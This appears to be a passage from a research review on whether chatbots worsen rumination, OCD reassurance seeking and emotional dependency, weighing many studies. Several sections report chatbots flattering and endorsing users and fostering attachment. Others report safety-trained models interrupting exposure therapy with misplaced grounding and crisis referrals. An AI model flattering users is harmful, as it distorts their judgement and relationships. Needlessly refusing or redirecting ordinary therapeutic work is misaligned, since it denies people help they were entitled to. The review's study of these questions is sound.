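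Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the *prevalence inflation hypothesis* in 2023, arguing that efforts to raise awareness of mental health may increase reported problems. Some of the increase would be harmless, because people would recognise symptoms they already had. The rest would come from people who learn to see ordinary unhappiness as a disorder, start to avoid things because of it, and develop real symptoms. Jones and colleagues consider a related explanation, that lessons draw vulnerable pupils' attention to distress without giving them enough help to manage it. They call the evidence for this weak and easy to overgeneralise.

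Defenders of the lessons point out that pupils hardly practised the skills at home, and in WISE Teens those who practised more did better. The dose may have been too low, or pupils who were coping well may have been more willing to practise. Better recognition of symptoms could explain some of the rise in depression scores, but it less easily explains worse relationships with parents. MYRIAD deserves more weight because it was much larger and randomised whole schools. Together, the two trials suggest that universal lessons are unlikely to cause large harm on average. Small harm to some vulnerable pupils is plausible, but neither trial shows that rumination caused it.

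### A listener that does not tire

Co-rumination requires a distressed person, a listener who keeps the subject going, and time. A chatbot can supply the listener and the time more reliably than a friend. If it restates the user's feelings and ends each reply with a question, it invites the user to keep talking about them. A friend eventually changes the subject, brings up her own troubles or goes to bed. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes one participant who took recurring anxieties to a companion at 2 am because they felt too repetitive for friends. This avoided Nolen-Hoeksema's fourth mechanism, wearing out friends, but those friends might also have lost patience and ended the conversation sooner.

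The research therefore predicts that open-ended chatbots increase this harm, mainly in people who already ruminate. It is unclear how many such people they reach. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of American adults used language models for mental health support. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England did, and that nearly all of them also had help from friends, family or professionals. As with the school lessons, many of the people reached will have no disorder. But chatbot users, unlike the pupils, choose when to start, and those who start most often may be the ones who are brooding.

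The wording of a chatbot's replies should matter a great deal. Suppose a woman writes to one at one in the morning, "Maya hasn't answered since Tuesday. Why do I always drive people away?" The chatbot could reply, "That sounds so painful, and it makes sense that you're exhausted by people leaving. When did you first start feeling this way? Tell me about the other times." Or it could reply, "Four days of silence would bother most people. What did you two last talk about? We could write her a two-line message now, and you could decide in the morning whether to send it."

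Both replies are kind. The first accepts her conclusion, drawn from one unanswered message, that people keep leaving her, and then asks for more examples. The second acknowledges the worry, returns to the single event and gives the conversation a natural place to end. The second could still be the wrong reply. If she has never told anyone about the earlier losses, she may need to talk about them, and a brisk offer to draft a message could feel dismissive. If she asks for a new draft every night, the help may become a form of reassurance seeking. Talking about distress becomes rumination when it is repeated, but a chatbot with no record of earlier conversations will respond each time as if she were raising the problem for the first time.

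### Tests on chatbots

Direct tests are few, and most are short or measure only something close to rumination. Chi and colleagues come closest to testing chatbot replies. They gave 2,991 Reddit posts, half venting and half asking for advice, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored how much each reply soothed the writer, offered another view of the situation, or endorsed the writer's own view.

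Both the friend and therapist roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role endorsed the writer's view more than the default did, by 0.21 standard deviations, and offered slightly fewer new perspectives, while the therapist role did the reverse. Venting also drew more endorsement than requests for advice. These results support the prediction for companion chatbots, which often play a friend. But each of the three kinds of reframing that the researchers looked for appeared in at least 68% of replies, and none of the three kinds of endorsement appeared in more than 40%. The study covers only first replies, so it can't show whether agreement builds up over a long conversation.

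Ordinary readers rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. They also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters both identified. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately on what counted as endorsement, but a developer who relies on users' ratings would still get little warning that a chatbot was encouraging rumination.

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 766 people who had filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. People with at least moderate depression symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the rest. They also had more months in which conversations about mental health made up over 5% of their use. Sustained self-blame or hopelessness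 appeared in 2.0% of their conversations, compared with 0.7% for the rest. A language model that nobody had validated for the purpose assigned these labels, and the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's mood. It does suggest that the people most likely to ruminate return to ChatGPT with their distress, often late at night, although these conversations are a small part of their use.

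*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of worse outcomes, from an experiment with 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked the treatment group to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the treatment group, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. Fréget suggested to Fortune that such conversations might sometimes prolong rumination, but he offered this as a guess (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Time away from other people could explain the result equally well. Being told to talk about themselves every day may also have given many participants a habit they would never have chosen.

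Other results suggest the opposite. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. But feeling better in the moment doesn't rule out later harm, and the friends in Rose's research presumably enjoyed their conversations too. *Moodie* (2026) measured rumination directly and found that participants reported less of it after a week with either a chatbot designed for people who fear missing out or a general-purpose one. But the study was small and had no group without a chatbot, so the decline might have happened anyway. *PAIR* (2026), a 14-day diary study of guided conversations about emotion, had 19 participants and also lacked a group without a chatbot.

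These studies leave the prediction plausible but unproven. A better test would randomly assign people who already ruminate to an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot that steers towards concrete questions, or no chatbot, and measure their repetitive thinking several months later.

### Exercises that reduce repetitive thinking

Written exercises on a screen can reduce repetitive negative thinking, a broader term that covers both rumination and worry. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* (Lehr, Freund and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 200 German-speaking adults who had high levels of it. Half worked through four online modules and used a phone app to record moments of gratitude, with written feedback from human coaches. The other half went on a waiting list. After three months, the programme group averaged 30.1 on a 60-point scale of repetitive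 negative thinking and the waiting-list group averaged 36.3, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Eleven of the 100 people in the programme had become reliably worse, compared with 14 of the 98 remaining controls.

Human support may not be essential, since an earlier version without coaches had almost identical effects. The contrast with Haeffel's workbook may instead come from the task. His students had to search for their negative thoughts and argue with them, while people doing the gratitude exercises focused on particular good events and often on something they could do, such as write a letter. That fits Watkins's distinction, although the trial wasn't designed to test it. The benefit was statistically clear only for people who started above about 30 on the scale, which may help explain why lessons for every pupil achieve so little.

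A chatbot can deliver exercises of this kind. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots on 2,922 people. Each chatbot followed a set sequence of steps, for example to help the user savour a good experience or express gratitude to a friend. The prediction of harm therefore applies much more to open-ended listening than to chatbots in general. A general-purpose chatbot can either listen or lead an exercise, but a distressed user is more likely to start by venting than to ask for a gratitude exercise.

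## Reassurance that keeps anxiety going

*Reassurance seeking* is repeatedly asking others for certainty that a feared thing is not true or will not happen, even after they have answered. It is common in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and carry out repeated acts (compulsions) to relieve the distress. Washing and checking are the best-known compulsions, but asking for reassurance is another, and a chatbot can easily provide that reassurance.

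### Doubt, relief and more doubt

Suppose a man feels a bump on the drive home and wonders whether he has hit a cyclist. His wife, who was in the car, tells him it was a pothole. He relaxes, but twenty minutes later it occurs to him that she may have been looking at her phone, so he asks again. The relief rewards him for asking, which makes him more likely to ask next time. He also never finds out what would have happened if he had left the doubt alone.

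In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, people with either condition said they asked for reassurance when they had thoughts, images or bodily sensations that they took as signs of danger. They found the urge hard to resist. Some also seemed to want to hand over responsibility. For example, if a driver fears having hit someone and his wife says that nobody was hurt, she shares the blame if somebody was.

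A single answer does no harm. Someone who finds a lump and asks a doctor about it wants information, and most people stop asking once they have it. The driver already has his information and is trying to get rid of a feeling.

### Why exposure therapists withhold the answer

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, a form of exposure therapy. The patient faces whatever sets off the obsession without carrying out the compulsion. The driver might take the same road at dusk without turning back to look or asking his wife about it that evening. He predicts that the doubt will become unbearable or that the police will come, and neither happens.

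Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain the benefit through a theory called inhibitory learning. Exposure builds a memory of safety that competes with the old link between the bump and catastrophe but doesn't erase it. The bigger the gap between what the patient expected and what happened, the more he learns. If his wife reassures him at seven o'clock, the test ends early, and he can attribute the quiet evening to her answer.

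Clinicians call it *accommodation* when relatives answer these questions or help the patient avoid what he fears. According to Zaboski and colleagues, accommodation often goes with worsening symptoms and a weaker response to treatment. Worse symptoms probably also lead to more accommodation, since sicker people ask more often and a frantic person is hard to refuse. The link fits the theory but doesn't show how much of the worsening the relatives' answers cause.

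### What changes when a chatbot answers

The driver's wife may stop reassuring him if she loses patience or talks to his therapist. A chatbot sets no such limit, and it answers in seconds at little or no cost. The driver can also add details, such as that he was doing 30 miles an hour or that the mirror had folded in, and get an answer fitted to each new doubt.

Privacy removes another limit on reassurance seeking. According to the OCD Center of Los Angeles, Parsons and Alden found that people often seek reassurance online when their obsessions feel taboo, partly to avoid the shame of confessing repeatedly to someone they know. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) found that guilt rose with the intensity of reassurance seeking. If guilt discourages some people from asking their families again, they may ask a chatbot more.

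All this suggests that chatbots strengthen the cycle in people who already have it, so that they ask questions more often and learn less from therapy. The size of the effect should depend on the product. Zaboski and colleagues argue that a model that hedges interferes less because it supplies less certainty. But they also cite evidence that people with OCD ask more insistently when an answer doesn't feel certain enough, so an answer like "it was probably a pothole" might lead to another question.

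Search engines, which people used for reassurance before chatbots existed, offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. A search for "headache" can turn up pages about brain tumours. A chatbot that replies calmly may frighten an anxious person less, but the relief rewards asking again. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* describes the direct evidence on chatbots and compulsive health searching as limited.

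### Reports from patients and clinicians

For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31, people described using AI for a compulsion, usually to get reassurance, confess something or have a decision made for them. One person suspected that their friends thought they were better, because they now took their strange questions to ChatGPT. Another used it to avoid asking their parents all the time. These people had at least partly replaced human reassurance with the chatbot's, so they may not have been getting much more of it in total. But the people around them could no longer see the problem, and a therapist who asked the family about progress would hear that the person was doing better.

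Many of the posters described their habit in clinical terms and wanted to stop. Unlike many people who ruminate, they often knew it was bad for them. In December 2025, a writer in Prospect described turning to ChatGPT "again and again" despite knowing that online reassurance was a destructive compulsion. A warning label would probably do little for someone who already knows the habit is harmful.

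Not every account was bad. One poster wrote that AI reassurance always ended the spiral, and another wrote that ChatGPT had refused to keep answering. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and was the only person who sorted them, so 31 in 100 is not an estimate of how many people with OCD do this. The posts also can't show whether anyone's disorder got worse.

Clinicians report similar cases. *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025) quotes Lisa Levine, a psychologist whose clients use ChatGPT compulsively. In *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy* (2026), Saini and Bailen regard soothing and reassuring answers as a much more common problem than the delusions and suicides that reach the news. Clinicians mostly see people who had problems, so their impressions are better evidence that the problem exists than that it is common.

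The main evidence on the other side comes from simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second model scored the replies for concerning behaviour. Replies were least concerning for OCD among the five vulnerabilities, and for reassurance among the six things users wanted. Replies to users with OCD were worse when they sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky.

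That is good evidence that chatbots seldom say anything alarming to these users in a short conversation. It is weaker evidence about the reassurance cycle, because each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges and the chatbots had no record of earlier ones. If the theory is right, the harm comes from getting kind answers every night for months, so ten of them would look harmless even if they were part of that pattern.

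A scoring system can even favour the soothing reply. In a test scenario from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and has an appointment booked. She asks for comfort instead of advice, although she says that reassurance helps for "maybe twelve minutes". The judges gave GPT-4.1's comforting reply 9.0 for restraint in giving advice and GPT-5's reply 4.5. The measure rewarded doing what she asked, even though her remark strongly suggested that comfort wouldn't help for long. Comfort may still have been right that night, since she could do little else before the appointment.

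### Prolonged exposure and how to spoil it

The most detailed test of whether chatbots undermine exposure concerns trauma. Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. People with the disorder often avoid the memory of what happened and anything that recalls it. The therapist first explains the method. In the next phase, imaginal exposure, the patient relives the event aloud, usually in the present tense, while the therapist keeps them focused on the memory and occasionally asks how distressed they are. Afterwards they discuss it. The patient learns that remembering the event is different from living through it, and that they can bear the distress without being rescued from it.

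Interrupting exposure can spoil it, even when the interruption is kind. *Grounding*, which means directing someone's attention to their breath, their feet or the room, can help a person who feels overwhelmed. During exposure, though, it takes the patient out of the memory, just as avoidance did. The patient may be safe, but needs to discover this rather than be told. Offering a crisis number implies that the memory itself is an emergency.

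Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested whether language models make these mistakes. They took 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions and had four models write the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had sorted the moments by severity. Three models, including GPT-5.4, then judged each reply on six criteria, including whether it acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it was appropriate for a therapist following the treatment.

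Acknowledgement averaged 0.91 for the weakest model and almost 1.00 for the others. The scores for therapeutic appropriateness were much lower, and fell as severity rose:

| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
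| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The judges also scored whether each reply suited the current phase of treatment. At the highest severity, Qwen and Gemini scored zero, and even Sonnet scored only 0.11.

Grounding was the most common fault. In one scenario, a patient reliving a car accident describes facing the oncoming traffic, frozen and shaking. The reference answer only asks for a distress rating. Qwen told the patient that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Gemini responded similarly and added a crisis line. In another scenario, a patient remembering a hostage situation reaches the moment when the sirens sound. Gemini advised following the instructions of the authorities on the scene, as if the event were happening now. The judges flagged 274 misplaced crisis referrals, including 139 from Gemini and two from Sonnet.

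The team also tested cognitive restructuring, a CBT exercise that involves challenging an unhelpful thought and replacing it with a more balanced one. On 146 ordinary exercises, all four models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 overall. The researchers then added a line such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises about everyday matters like housework and sleep. GPT-OSS-20B completed both steps of the exercise 71% of the time, down from 92%. Sonnet usually did the exercise, but its score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61, while Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

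### Was safety training to blame?

Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for calming people down and referring them to help. This is plausible, and the grounding replies look like what such training would produce. But they didn't compare any model with a version of itself that lacked the training, and Sonnet, which has also had safety training, did best in the exposure test. The paper gives the instructions for the restructuring exercise but not for the exposure part, so the models may not have been told clearly enough what kind of session they were in.

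The most striking figures come from only six scenarios. With three judges, each model received 18 verdicts, so a score of 0.33 means six approvals and 0.72 means 13. A second table lists Sonnet at 0.33 for the same scenarios, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The near-crisis scores are more reliable because they cover 175 scenarios, and the three weaker models still failed in 38% to 52% of those verdicts.

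Even the severity labels are doubtful. The top level was for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, yet it includes the hostage scenario, in which the patient is only recalling a past event. In assigning that label, GPT-5.4 seems to have treated a memory as a present danger, the same error the judges criticized in Gemini.

No clinician scored the replies, and the model judges disagreed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 52% of the replies therapeutically appropriate, while GPT-5.4 rated 90% appropriate. The researchers think Opus was the better judge because it recognised the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 scored the replies as general emotional support. Their examples support this view, but human therapists would have to confirm it. On false reassurance, the judges agreed no more often than they would by chance. Sonnet, the best-rated model, used the words "you are safe" in 34.4% of its replies,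 and GPT-OSS-20B, the worst-rated, used them in 1.6%. Either the phrase does less damage than the researchers believe or the judges mostly overlooked it.

The restructuring results don't repeat the exposure results, although the paper presents them as doing so. Qwen and Gemini did badly in one test and almost perfectly in the other. Sonnet's supposed failure was to acknowledge that a client had mentioned thoughts of self-harm, do the exercise, and then check on the client's safety, as many therapists would. The judges found no safety response from Qwen or Gemini in those 29 exercises, which is more worrying.

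How much caution is appropriate depends mostly on context. A therapist who lets a patient relive a memory while shaking has assessed that patient, agreed on a plan, and can stop the exercise. A general-purpose chatbot that receives "I'm facing oncoming traffic, I can't move" from a stranger has no such assessment or plan, so it can't be sure whether the person is describing a memory. Mistaking a memory for an emergency spoils an exercise that the person can repeat, but after the opposite mistake somebody may die. Caution is therefore a reasonable default for a general-purpose chatbot, though asking "Is this happening now?" would often be better than assuming. The same caution is a defect in a product that offers prolonged exposure. The study is a good reason not to use these models as exposure therapists without further work, but it does little to justify removing their caution elsewhere.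 Crisis referral in ordinary conversations raises separate problems.

This defence doesn't apply to the driver in the pothole example, because nobody is in danger. Reassuring him may be the riskier choice once he has heard the same answer several times.

### Answering once

A chatbot could answer a question normally the first time and respond differently when the user repeats it. On the fourth request it might reply, "I've answered this three times tonight, and I don't think a fourth answer would help for long. Could you leave it until morning and see what happens to the worry?" This reply is friendly but doesn't give the user more certainty. Barkhuff suggests a similar approach, and also suggests pausing conversations that have gone on for hours.

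It would be hard to do well. The driver can open a new conversation, and a chatbot without memory can't detect that the question is a repeat. Barkhuff cites an estimate that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed, so the chatbot can't rely on users to mention a diagnosis. It also has to detect when a question has really changed, for example if the teacher's lump has doubled in size and she needs a new answer.

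Redirecting a chatbot early may help a little. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale of concern. Those conversations covered many kinds of vulnerability, so the result is only weak evidence about OCD in particular.

Zaboski and colleagues propose that patients and clinicians reduce the questions in steps. The patient first allows himself one question with no rephrasing, then makes small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later makes them without it. He can also instruct the chatbot to refuse reassurance, but checking whether the instruction still works may become a new compulsion. They would leave useful habits alone, such as getting help with emails. To tell the two kinds of use apart, they suggest asking how the patient knows when to stop.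 He is seeking reassurance if he stops when the answer feels right rather than when a task is done.

Zaboski and colleagues note that nobody has evaluated these strategies or tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure. *VChatter* (2025) comes closest to a trial of an exposure chatbot. Ten people did simulated exposure for social anxiety with AI characters for six days, and the researchers compared their anxiety before and after. The study had no control group and didn't test withholding reassurance. One experiment Zaboski and colleagues propose would vary properties of the answers, such as speed and certainty, while keeping the source the same. Chatbots suit this experiment well because a researcher can set them to delay or hedge answers far more consistently than a relative could.

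## Dependency on the therapist or the chatbot

Some patients rely on a therapist for their decisions, their comfort and their hope of getting better. Reliance on a helper becomes *dependency* when it weakens a person's own coping or other relationships. Much reliance does neither. A severely depressed woman may need her therapist's help to plan each day for the first two weeks. If she plans her own days by the third month, the early reliance has worked. If she no longer trusts a plan the therapist hasn't approved, or has stopped confiding in her sister because the therapist understands her better, she has become dependent.

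### How clinicians measure it

The psychiatrists Michael Berk and Gordon Parker argued in 2009 that therapy needs some dependence to work, but that this dependence can start early, grow and undermine a patient's confidence in managing alone. In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) suggest that dependence might grow because patients come to see friends and family as poor substitutes for a therapist, much as people in a romantic relationship tend to think less of other possible partners. A patient who then asks less of her friends will get less from them, which makes the therapist seem even more necessary.

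The simplest way to measure dependency is to ask people about it. In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, which used the Negative Effects Questionnaire, 11.3% of 653 people reported dependency on the treatment and 10.4% reported dependency on the therapist. Most had answered a call in the media, so the rates may not apply to patients in general. An earlier survey that Geurtzen and colleagues cite found that 18% of patients and former patients felt, or had felt, highly dependent on their therapist. The highest figure comes from *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, in which 45.2% of 52 people reported dependence. They had chronic depression and had spent 12 weeks in hospital, in a treatment that deliberately uses the relationship with the therapist.

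Geurtzen and colleagues wrote a longer questionnaire and tested it on 742 Dutch outpatients. Its 18 items cover leaving decisions to the therapist, needing contact with the therapist, and seeing no other source of help. One item reads, "I live from treatment session to treatment session." The team dropped items such as "My therapist really understands me" because they seemed to describe a healthy bond. Any measure of dependency on chatbots should likewise distinguish dependency from liking the chatbot, which is not evidence of harm.

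Patients with higher dependency scores had somewhat worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.21) but a better working relationship with their therapist (about 0.3). Their scores were barely correlated with how much support they felt they got from friends and family (−0.08). The correlation with symptoms of a dependent personality was also modest (0.28), which suggests that the treatment itself contributes to the dependency. However, the personality questionnaire was not very reliable, which would weaken any correlation with it.

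It is unclear whether dependency makes treatment less effective. In the inpatient study, patients who reported more dependence were less likely to be responding to treatment six months after leaving hospital. But they answered the questionnaire 6 to 12 months after leaving, when those who had relapsed may have felt more in need of a therapist. Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, measured dependency four times during an eight-week day programme for 100 people, nearly all of them depressed. In the main analysis, only the scale measuring how far patients saw no other source of help predicted worse depression. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with a score 0.44 points worse on a 27-point depression scale, a very small difference.

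Dependency fell by about 0.6 standard deviations during the programme. The patients also improved, and nobody knows which change led to the other. Still, if dependency normally declines as treatment works, a rising score is more worrying than a high score at the start.

### Limits that a chatbot lacks

Patients in that programme had one individual session a week and knew when treatment would end, and their therapists received weekly supervision. Each of these arrangements can limit dependency, though therapists may not think of all of them as protection against it.

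| Limit in therapy | How it can reduce dependency | General-purpose or companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sessions | The patient has to cope alone between them | Available at any hour |
| Fees or a limited allowance of sessions | Somebody has to ask whether more therapy is worth it | Another hour often costs the user nothing |
| A planned ending | The patient prepares to manage without the therapist | No ending |
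| Supervision | A colleague can notice that the therapist is encouraging reliance | Usually nobody reviews one user's progress |
| A therapist who aims to become unnecessary | The therapist hands decisions back | Depends on training, and the maker may profit from continued use |

These limits often fail. A quarter of the Dutch outpatients had already attended more than 173 sessions in their current treatment. Some of the Swedish clinicians whom Bystedt and colleagues surveyed saw long treatments as a major risk for dependency, and thought therapists often forget that treatment should make patients more self-reliant. Therapists who charge by the session also have a financial reason to continue treatment, and some may enjoy being needed.

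A chatbot company also has mixed incentives. A subscriber who writes all night costs more to serve than one who writes twice a week, so the company may not want such heavy use. But it does want subscribers to renew, and they are more likely to if they can't imagine coping without the product.

Geurtzen and colleagues list help that institutions provide on demand at any hour among the suggested causes of dependency. Chatbots normally work this way, so the clinical research predicts more dependency on open-ended chatbots than on therapists, especially among people who see few other sources of help. A therapy chatbot that offers a short course with an ending should carry less risk.

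### Time spent with ChatGPT

The best-known test is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The dependence scale covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

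People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this was not a randomised comparison. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't account for later events, such as a man's girlfriend leaving him in the second week, which could make him both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier. Average loneliness and average human contact both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

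The results for voice are also hard to interpret. At equal daily use, people with either voice were less dependent than people who typed. But voice users talked for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 minutes by text. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore undoes part of the randomisation, because it sets typical voice users against unusually keen text users.

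Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. These results don't fit well with the idea that dependence grows mainly out of intimate talk, and a company that looked for it only in emotional conversations could miss some of it.

Use in this trial was also rather light, even among the heaviest users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the most active participant averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore can't show what several hours a day would do, or rule out severe cases like those in Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, where 13.0% of 185 self-selected reports of harm mentioned compulsive use.

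In a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. The power users' conversations more often contained signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. In a survey with 4,076 responses, however, power users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to say that changes to its voice or personality would upset them, and most did not see it as a friend. This pattern is consistent with a rare problem concentrated in a few people, but also with a product that attracts a few people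 who were already struggling.

### Warmth, flattery and attachment

Researchers can randomise how a chatbot behaves more easily than how long people use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a chosen trait. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version about either emotional or political topics for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

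At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people who talked to warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better or worse, and any true difference was probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations either way. There was also no clear difference in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

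Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. They saw it in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person developed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one.

The pattern is much weaker than clinical dependency. A person could show it by enjoying the conversations a little less each week and becoming a little sadder to see them end. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people can miss something and still cope well without it. In Glanert's study, patients' need for contact with their therapist fell as the end of therapy approached, whereas sadness at parting from the AI rose, even with the cold versions. The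 therapists had an ending to prepare their patients for, and the AI did nothing comparable. But the measures and the people were too different for this contrast to be more than a hint.

People were most attached to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was about that warm. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, so a developer could probably reduce warmth somewhat without making a chatbot less useful.

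*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than it was. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect on loneliness. Still, the word games are a reminder that people form habits around many pleasant things without necessarily becoming attached to them.

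Flattery may also make people return to a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who used the flattering version were more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

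That last figure is the main evidence for the "dependence" in the title. It comes from one question after one conversation, so it measures an intention to return. The comparison was also lopsided, because the researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather return to a chatbot that flatters them than to one that condemns them, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer flattery to fair advice.

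The unwillingness to make amends may matter more for dependency. If a woman quarrels with her sister and a chatbot persuades her that she has nothing to apologise for, she may lose the person she would have called the next time she needed to talk. The chatbot then becomes more important to her even though it has not improved. The experiments measured only intentions, so this route to dependency is plausible but has not been observed.

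### Does use cause loneliness?

Lonely people look for company, so heavy users would be lonelier than average even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Surveys taken at a single time can't distinguish this from chatbots making people lonelier. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but couldn't show whether the chatbot had replaced friends or made up for a lack of them. Session length had no clear direct link with loneliness.

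Following people over time gives somewhat better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because those people had less contact with others. But nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out. An event such as a divorce could also both reduce someone's human contact and make a chatbot more attractive.

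The strongest study design is to have users give up the chatbot. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

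Most of these people had no emotional relationship with ChatGPT, and 84.4% used it most often to get things done. The likely explanation is that someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet asks a colleague instead, which can lead to more social contact, such as having lunch together. Participants knew which group they were in, though, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good.

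Conversely, in the French experiment by Fréget and colleagues, loneliness rose among people who had to start holding personal conversations with AI. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that using AI can itself make people slightly lonelier. The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't contradict them, because it randomised people among AI models and had no randomised group that went without AI. The average effects look small, and the correlation between heavy use and loneliness probably exaggerates them.

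### The case for relying on a chatbot

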